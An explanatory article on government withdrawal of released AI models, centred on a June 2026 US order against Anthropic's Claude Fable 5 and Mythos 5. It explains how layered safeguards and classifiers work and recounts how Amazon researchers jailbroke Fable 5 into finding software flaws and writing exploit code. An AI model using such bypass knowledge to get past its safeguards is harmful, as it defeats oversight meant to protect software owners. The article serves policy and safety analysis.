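# Government withdrawal of AI models after release safeguards fail

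## How release safeguards work and how a state can intervene

A government withdraws an AI model when it ends or suspends access to a model that a company has already released. These are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and then answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks without help. Companies put release safeguards around the most capable models, such as refusals, filters and access limits, which are meant to stop people from using them to do serious harm. Sometimes a researcher or an attacker gets past these safeguards. Officials then have to judge how much danger that creates and whether to step in or leave the repair to the company.

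In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bloomberg called the order unprecedented in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### Why a company releases a model it considers dangerous

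Many of the abilities that make these models dangerous also make them valuable, and specialists call such abilities dual use. Often the good and bad uses differ only in who is asking. A model that finds flaws in software can help the owner fix them or a thief break in. A model that predicts how a genetic change affects the shell of a virus is useful for gene therapy, but it might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

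A developer can restrict a model to trusted users. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its safeguards were now robust enough for a general release, and it released a new model in two forms. The public got Fable 5, which had a full set of safeguards, and the Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic argued that programmers and scientists could benefit greatly from such a model and seldom touch the dangerous topics. In its early data, more than 95% of sessions never triggered the new filters. A general release also makes commercial sense, since a model open to everyone has far more paying customers.

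OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), similarly allows the company to deploy a model with "High" capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. OpenAI decides what is sufficient. The case for release therefore depends on the safeguards, and if they fail badly, the company has sold access to a model that, by its own account, could cause severe harm.

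### The layers around a model

The oldest safeguard is refusal training, in which the company trains the model to decline harmful requests. It works most of the time, but users have long found ways around it, so companies no longer rely on it alone.

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's version works in two stages. First, a probe, which is a detector that needs very little compute, screens all traffic by reading the main model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text). When the probe flags an exchange, a more powerful classifier examines both sides of the conversation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this adds about 1% to the computation required. If the second classifier labels the exchange dangerous, an older and weaker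 model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5, and the user gets a notice. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

In a later account of its cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorted requests into four groups. Ransomware is prohibited. Writing code that exploits a flaw is high-risk dual use, and Fable 5 should block it until the company has better ways of restricting access to known good actors. Finding flaws that other models can already find is low-risk, and debugging is benign. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this buffer the safety margin. As a result, the model refuses some ordinary work, and a person who gets past the classifier may obtain only harmless material from within the margin.

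Access tiers limit the riskier version of a model to vetted users, as with Mythos 5. The last safeguard is monitoring, which reviews requests after they have been made. Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days so that its staff can look for attacks spread over many requests that each look harmless.

Engineers call the combination defence in depth. If two layers each miss one bad request in ten, and their misses are independent, one bad request in a hundred gets past both. In practice the figure will be higher, because an attacker who knows about both layers will look for wording that beats them together. Still, the layers are partly separate. When one researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the method only got the model past its conversational refusals and left the classifiers working. Anthropic has an interest in saying so,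 but a report that "the safeguards failed" leaves open which ones did.

### Jailbreaks, and when one matters

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. The user might split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts, or run a program that keeps rewording the request until one version works. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Universal jailbreaks worry safety researchers far more because an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each step of an attack.

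Anthropic has described universal jailbreaks in different ways. In its launch announcement, the term meant a method that lets someone use the model as if the safeguards were absent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the launch, describes a single method that unlocks "most or all cyber tasks". After the June order, the company referred to an entire class of harmful behaviours. A method that unlocked half of all hacking tasks might count under one description but not another, so a claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak needs to include the definition used.

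No company promises that its model can't be jailbroken. The *System Card* gives a more modest target, which is for the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Anthropic wants the remaining jailbreaks either to be narrow or to take so much time and effort to produce that monitoring catches them first.

How much a successful jailbreak matters depends largely on marginal uplift, which is what a model lets a user do beyond what other available tools and models already allow. Some evaluators use "uplift" more loosely, for the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows. Anthropic illustrates marginal uplift with Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbroken model that could find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been a serious concern, but the same ability gives an attacker no advantage today because every scanner detects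 the flaw.

In July 2026 the company published a draft scale for jailbreaks that starts from this capability gain and also considers how many different tasks the jailbreak works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak that provides no capability gain scores zero overall.

If each company compares its model with what its rivals have already released, every careless release makes the next one look harmless. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which sets out a minimum standard from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that some companies' defences were hardened while others were quick and cheap to break, so a terrorist refused by one model could look for another. This weakens a government's case for acting against a single model whose leak adds little to the existing risk, but strengthens the case for looking at the whole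 market.

### Testing the model and testing the safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually with its safeguards switched off. Testers might give the model a list of web browser crashes and see whether it can build a working attack from any of them. They use the result to estimate how much harm the model could enable if every safeguard failed.

A safeguard evaluation measures how hard it is to get dangerous help from the model as released. Testers play the attacker and count the hours, attempts or money it takes. If the model fails to complete a hacking task, the safeguards may have blocked it or the task may have been beyond it, and only the first is evidence that the safeguards work. Anthropic dealt with this by choosing tasks that its older, weaker models could usually complete. Even then, a failed search for a jailbreak proves less than a successful one. When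 its testers found no universal jailbreak, *AI Security Leaderboard* reports a lower bound on what one would cost, if one exists.

Assessing a model's risk requires testing both its abilities and its safeguards, because good safeguards can block access to dangerous abilities, and weak ones may expose nothing useful to an attacker. A jailbreak report establishes only that a particular prompt produced a particular answer. For the jailbreak to be dangerous, the answer must be correct, complete enough to use, and beyond what the attacker could get elsewhere. The technique must also work again, on targets that matter, and the attacker must finish before the company notices and cuts off the account.

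Small breaches still matter because a narrow jailbreak can be developed into a broader one. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute needed about two more days to extend a method that worked on single questions to some multi-step tasks. A lack of known harm in the first days after a release is also weak evidence of safety, since attackers do not disclose what they are doing.

### Hosted and open-weight models

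All of this assumes that the company controls users' access to the model, as it does when the model is hosted. A hosted model runs on the company's servers or those of partners such as Amazon and Google. Every request passes through those servers, and the company can add a classifier, close an account or shut the model down within hours. A shutdown does not recover what users have already taken from the model, which may include answers collected in bulk to train a competing model, a practice called distillation.

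Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model. A state can forbid companies to host or distribute the model, but neither the state nor the developer can recall or switch off copies that people already have on their own machines. The download does not include classifiers that run on a company's servers, and a user can retrain the model to remove its refusals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared open models with and without their safeguards and found that the gap in dangerous ability grew with model size, though it covered only two model families, both now old.

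### The government testers

In the United States, the main testing body is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department's standards institute. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report in Independent en Español. Companies have voluntarily agreed to show CAISI their models before release. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), attributes the government's leverage to such agreements in the case of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI delayed at official request.

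The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does the same kind of work for the British government, and tested Mythos 5's abilities and Fable 5's safeguards. The US National Security Agency, which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects government systems, has a Super Intelligence Security Center. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the centre worked with CAISI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA to write voluntary guidance on AI agents that escape their controls during training or testing. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which also lets the Commission evaluate those models itself.

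### What a state can do

The mildest response is a private notice. Officials tell the company what they have learned, and its engineers try to reproduce the problem and fix it, ideally before anyone else learns how the technique works. The government can go further and ask for a patch, which it may then want to test. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique behind the June order in over 99% of cases, and that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the patch. The patch also makes Fable 5 refuse harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

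A government can also ask the company to disable one function and leave the rest running. On a hosted model, this may only require changing which requests a classifier flags. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company later narrowed the range of questions it redirected. Anthropic was loosening its own rule, but officials could ask a company to tighten one in the same way.

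Officials might also limit who has access to a model. They can confine it to vetted organisations, as they did on 26 June when they let a set of US organisations return to Mythos 5, or exclude users by country or nationality. How precisely such a limit can be applied depends on the company's means of enforcing it. Anthropic could not tell foreign nationals from Americans in real time, so a restriction on foreign nationals led to a suspension for all users.

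Suspension temporarily takes the model from everyone, including hospitals, programmers and people who use it to defend networks. It allows time for tests and repairs, and the government can reverse it. Permanent withdrawal makes sense only if officials conclude that no repair would be enough. A ban on one named model may also become outdated quickly. Fable 5's successor followed in less than three months, and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) again describes one model in two forms with different safeguards.

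Any of these steps can be a mistake, and so can doing nothing. Perez compares the problem with the red button beside an escalator, which bystanders may fail to press while someone is being hurt, or may press for no reason and throw people off their feet. Anyone can see the hazard on an escalator, but very few people can see it in a jailbreak, so it matters whether they have a full record of the prompts and answers or a second-hand description. It also matters who has checked the evidence, since the company knows the model best and has the most to lose from a bad finding, and who among customers, rival companies and the public is told the reasons. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Responsibility for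 errors has to be settled too. If officials stop a safe model, its users bear the loss. If officials test a repaired model and agree to its return, and an attacker then breaks it, someone has to decide whether the company alone is still to blame.

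## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the June order three days after Anthropic released the two models, and he withdrew it 18 days later. The dates and much of the wording are well established. The reasons are less certain, because most public information about them comes from officials and company insiders who spoke to reporters anonymously, and both groups had reputations to protect.

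### Relations before the launch

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Contract talks had failed because the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the administration then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label no US business had received before. The label keeps Anthropic's models out of the military and contractors' work for the Pentagon. The Pentagon, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, imposed it on 3 March, according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Politico's reconstruction of the June events. It was still in force in mid-June, according to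 Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026).

Relations improved in April, when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and worked with security agencies to decide who should get it. The administration later approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise, Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* relays the same report and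 suggests that the directive may have been ready in advance. If so, the jailbreak may explain the timing of the order better than the decision to issue it.

### The launch and the Amazon report

Anthropic released the models on Tuesday 9 June with strong claims about Fable 5's safeguards. It says it doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. The company had also warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks would turn up, so a narrow bypass in the first week would not contradict its promises. Much of the later argument was about whether the bypass was narrow.

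It is unclear how far the government had agreed to the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Another person close to the company told Politico only that officials had raised no objection in several conversations. But an administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic "to pause releasing the latest models" (quoted in Transformer, *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*). This could refer to a request before the launch or to the calls three days after it. Under Executive Order 14409, signed a week before the launch, companies were to share models voluntarily, so an informal approval would not have bound anyone.

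Amazon's researchers began testing Fable 5 almost immediately. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the researchers' report, described their method in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). The researchers used a series of prompts to get Fable 5 to find software flaws and write test scripts, which someone could turn into code demonstrating an attack. They tried the method on publicly known flaws and on programs in which they had planted flaws.

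Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, according to Herrera and Nolan. Their sources say the White House found out almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. However, a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, found it unclear whether the White House had asked for the tests. It is therefore also unclear whether the discovery resulted from government oversight or officials learned of the problem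 because an investor in Anthropic happened to mention it.

Reports also differ on how many companies had found a workaround. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says that Amazon and five other companies found one that gave access to the model's full cyber abilities, whereas Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. The report does not name the other five companies. Their findings would matter a good deal, because Anthropic's defence addressed only the jailbreak it knew about.

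### Friday 12 June

By Friday morning the matter had reached the most senior White House officials. Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials met to discuss it, and Bessent joined remotely. They then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials later said the company had told them he was at a wellness retreat, which an Anthropic spokesperson called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said officials first asked for Amodei around noon and spoke to him by phone within 75 minutes. Another source told Fox Business that company executives were in touch within 15 minutes. The two times are compatible, since Anthropic says it offered other senior leaders while Amodei was unavailable.

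Amodei took part in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* gives the fullest account of what followed, mostly from the government side. Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and posed less risk than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards. The officials urged him to take the model down voluntarily and work with them on the flaw. He asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

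A senior White House official said the export controls came only "after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or even asked for cooperation, and that the White House had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without details of the threat. Both accounts could be partly true. If "around noon" means Washington time, about four hours passed between Amodei's first call and the letter, enough time for several calls and an ultimatum. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, instead treats the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the order. Herrera and Nolan put the deadline before the letter, which fits the company's version better.

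Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. Until further notice, he required the company to apply for an "individually-validated license" before sending the models to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person" wherever located. He warned of criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

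Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported that he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The reports can both be accurate, because Lutnick cited a type of danger that the export rules recognise but apparently gave no facts showing that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 presented it. According to Anthropic, he did not describe the jailbreak either, so the company had to infer from the phone calls what it was supposed to fix.

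### Why everyone lost access

US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Under the order, a French engineer in California therefore counted the same as a customer in Paris, and so did Anthropic's own foreign employees. The courts have not settled whether using a model over the internet is an export at all, but Anthropic complied at once. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it had both models offline for everyone by 10 pm.

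Transformer argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans too. In that afternoon's calls, officials had asked for the model's complete removal before turning to a rule about foreigners, which supports this reading. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that a total shutdown may also have served Anthropic politically. Still, no published account describes a nationality check that the company could have put in place that evening.

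The shutdown affected many people besides those Lutnick had named as a risk. The MP Al Carns told reporters that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5, and several European politicians took the episode as proof that they shouldn't depend on American AI. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions.

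### The two accounts

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the most detailed public defence of the order. He wrote on X on Saturday 13 June that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of the barriers between Fable 5 and the full cyber abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government reluctantly issued the export control. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks calling what the jailbreak unlocked a "cyber weapon". Sacks also wrote that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

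Sacks opened the post by saying that he had talked to people inside and outside government and was setting out "what I believe to be true". He did not claim to have been on the calls. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces part of the post.

Anthropic responded on the night of the order. It said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic argued that recalling models over findings like this one would stop new releases across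 the industry.

Both sides agree that Amodei did not take the model down when officials asked. It is much less certain that he refused to repair it. Sacks says he did, a source close to the company denies it, and the anonymous officials in Politico's account say he asked for time. A company can switch off a hosted model quickly, but training and testing a new classifier takes longer, so a 90-minute deadline to fix the flaw or withdraw the model left withdrawal as the only practical option.

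Anthropic complained about missing evidence, but if Amazon had already sent it the findings, the company knew roughly what the argument was about. It still lacked the government's confirmation that Amazon's report was the whole basis for the order, and it couldn't answer anything further that the NSA or other companies might have found. Anthropic's description of the finding also changed. On 12 June it mentioned only the identification of known flaws. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, while maintaining that every weaker model it tried could do the same. Whether that makes the finding minor depends on the comparison tests.

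Officials put a lot of weight on the company's attitude. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that the "crux of the issue" was Anthropic's lack of seriousness, and a senior official used the word "recklessness" to Fox Business. Several Fox Business sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of Executive Order 14409. Officials were also baffled that Amodei, who had compared the dangers of his technology to a nuclear bomb, would not switch it off over a known flaw. Amodei had argued in an essay that same month that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but he had tied that power to third-party assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein doubts that Amodei meant a letter without standards, based on contested facts.

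### Who decided, and who checked the finding

Lutnick signed the letter, but the decision seems to have started with Bessent and the White House. According to the Washington Examiner, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Bessent decided on the restriction and that President Trump approved it soon afterwards. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that Lutnick talked to Amodei on Friday while his department drew up the letter. Politico's *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026) cites a person familiar with the discussions, who said that the president brought Lutnick in and that Lutnick became more involved over the weekend, because he oversees export policy.

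Before the order, White House officials asked the NSA to examine the vulnerabilities, and it replied that it believed users could strip away Fable 5's guardrails, WIRED reports. A White House official told Politico that they then felt they had "proof". It isn't clear whether the NSA ran the technique itself or only read Amazon's material, and it had about a day at most. Its reported answer also concerned whether the bypass worked, which Anthropic largely accepted. The dispute was about how much an attacker would gain from it. If the Washington Post is right that the NSA already wanted emergency export controls, the White House sought a second opinion from an agency that had argued for the same outcome.

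The reconstructions by Politico, WIRED and Fortune do not name CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, as a reviewer of the Amazon finding. In these accounts, its researchers appear on Monday 15 June, in talks with Anthropic after both models had gone offline. In July, testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, made CAISI's role less clear. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reported. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was a job for another part of the department and named CAISI. He may have meant that CAISI had assessed the jailbreak before 12 June, or only that it assesses frontier models in general, as it had done with Anthropic's for some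 time.

Kessler said that no interagency review took place and none was required, because is-informed letters don't go through the same process as licence applications. So the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to sign off on the order.

### The possible motives

In Semafor, Albergotti (2026) reported a possible reason for the order that neither side had mentioned. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cites one person familiar with the matter, who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Nobody has publicly identified the group or said how it gained access. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. Forecast International found the claim curious because officials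 would plausibly have told the company about such access.

The scope of the order fits this explanation rather well. Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to approved partners, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 is a poor reason to restrict it. Concern about who those partners were would be a better reason. Lutnick's warning about military intelligence users also supports this explanation, but only weakly, because the export rule he appears to have used requires a risk of that kind, so the phrase may be a formality.

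An administration official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. On that view, repairing Fable 5 would not have been enough to bring it back immediately.

The order may also have been connected to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, though Sacks denied any link. Hegseth celebrated the order by writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out of its building. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, and Rozenshtein notes that this is consistent with a campaign to punish the company. An administration official told Axios that the treatment differed because no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level of capability.

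The case that the order was revenge is weaker than Hegseth's remark suggests. His department doesn't run export controls, and he isn't on the lists of officials on the calls. The warning came from a company with billions invested in Anthropic. In late June, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). But that was a request made before release, while Anthropic got a legal order after release. The feud probably made officials less willing to give Amodei the time he asked for, even if it did not cause the order.

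### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by the weekend, and on Monday 15 June they met CAISI researchers and Cairncross's office at the Commerce Department. Lutnick joined by phone from the G7 summit in France. WIRED reports that the controls were still in place when the talks ended. It also reports that the department was willing to find a way to bring Fable 5 back, but would probably require Anthropic to resolve the jailbreak concerns fully. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass. No company knows how to build such guardrails, so if officials did demand them, the government later settled for much less.

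Lutnick first relaxed the order in a letter of 26 June. He wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", and that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to the organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees. Access for everyone else still required permission, and Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed.

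Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. That makes sense if the Commerce Department was mainly concerned with who had access, because it could approve the users of Mythos 5 one organisation at a time, whereas with Fable 5 it had to rely on the safeguards.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. He told Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" to export or transfer them, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In a post on X, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said his department had "worked closely with Anthropic to analyze and approve Fable 5". He gave alignment across the government and American leadership in AI as the aims, and did not mention the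 jailbreak. He used the word "approve" even though the executive order had set up a voluntary process.

Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order, first on Anthropic's own services and later through the cloud companies. Mythos 5 returned only to the US organisations approved on 26 June. Although the licence requirement no longer applied, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners.

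In the same announcement the company made four commitments to the government:

- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give designated agencies expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. Its own staff will work alongside the government's testers.
- When it finds significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, it will investigate quickly and notify officials. It will let them test the new safeguards independently, and show them its reports on attackers before publication.
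- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and rival companies towards a common voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic said that these reflected both existing work and new proposals. They have no deadlines or penalties and don't give officials a veto over a release. Lutnick's letter of 26 June may refer to something broader, since he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He didn't elaborate, so it is unclear whether the company also promised privately to hold back future models on request.

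The settlement left the government free to do the same again. Bove (2026) called the settlement a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process.

### What the government has not disclosed

Members of Congress struggled to learn even what kind of order it was. On 18 June, six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They were still relying on press accounts and conversations with experts to understand the letter. They asked which technical evaluations the department had used and who had prepared them, whether it had held other models to the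 same standard, when it first raised its concerns with Anthropic, and what would persuade it to restore access. They requested answers by 26 June and offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary.

Reporters have quoted from all three of Lutnick's letters, and Anthropic has published its own account. Under questioning, Kessler confirmed that there was no interagency review but would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House.

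Other material has not been made public. Amazon declined to discuss its exchanges with officials. Anthropic showed the researchers' report to Moussouris, so at least one outside expert has been able to judge it. The NSA's conclusion is known only through anonymous officials. Axios saw the letter of 26 June but did not name the organisations listed in it.

The evidence of Chinese access, if any exists, remains unknown, as does the level of danger at which the Commerce Department would act against another model. It is also unclear why the order was lifted. By 30 June, CAISI had tested Anthropic's new classifier, Anthropic had made its commitments, and the government had had more than two weeks to strengthen its own systems. Any of these could have been decisive. In his post on X and the passages of his letters that reporters have quoted, Lutnick cited no test result and no threshold that Fable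 5 had failed on 12 June and met on 30 June.

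## Testing whether the reported jailbreak was dangerous

Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic does not contest this, but it disagreed with the government about marginal uplift, meaning whether someone who copied the researchers could have done anything that other tools didn't already allow.

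Testers can partly assess the danger by giving the tasks the jailbroken model completed to weaker models already on the market. If those models do equally well, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new on those tasks, but if they fail, it unlocked an ability the safeguards were meant to block.

### The comparison with other models

Anthropic ran such a comparison and announced the result on 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls. It said that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. It listed eight: its own Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, as well as Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

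If this is right, it badly weakens the case for the order. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. Kimi K2.7 is open-weight, so no US order can take it away from an attacker who already has a copy. Opus 4.8 answers when Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, so a blocked user might have obtained the same vulnerabilities from it.

Anthropic published very little about how it ran the test, omitting how many vulnerabilities there were, how many attempts each model got, how much help the testers gave and who judged the answers. "Could identify" might describe a model that succeeds every time or once in fifty tries, a difference that would matter to an attacker searching thousands of programs. "Many" could still be true if some models failed to find the vulnerabilities. Haiku 4.5, for example, appears only in the list for the exploit demonstration. Anthropic reviewed Amazon's evidence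 with Amazon and the government, but it does not say that either repeated the comparison. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* notes that Anthropic tested only a handful of models, although it agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most.

Anthropic did not pick the tasks, which counts in its favour. They came from Amazon's report, and Moussouris, the security expert who read it, told the Washington Examiner that it discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code. Published and planted flaws are sensible for testing a bypass, because the tester already knows the right answers, but they are poor for comparing strong models with weak ones. If every model finds all the flaws, the test can't show which model is best, a problem known as a ceiling effect. A model may also have read about published flaws in training and may be remembering the answer.

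The comparison is fairly good evidence that the material in Amazon's report was harmless, but much weaker evidence about what the same technique would have produced on a harder target.

Outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly while Amazon's report remains unpublished. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes the open letter to Lutnick in which dozens of security professionals backed Anthropic's conclusion. They wrote that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi could reproduce the reported findings. But Moussouris was the only signatory who had read Amazon's report, so the others were relying on their general experience with these models.

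The letter also conflicts with Anthropic's account of how capable the models are. The signatories said that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic says that Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If Anthropic is right, it matters a great deal whether bypassing Fable 5's safeguards could give users access to that ability, whereas if the signatories are right, it hardly matters whether the safeguards hold.

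### The one outside reader

Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. Anthropic had shared it with her privately and asked for her opinion. She told Matteo Wong of The Atlantic that she was not paid for it (quoted in Willison, 2026).

She thought the researchers had not really bypassed anything. People who defend software need a model that can fix the bugs in a file, explain why the fix matters and write tests to confirm that it works. She called this the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defence, and argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing code.

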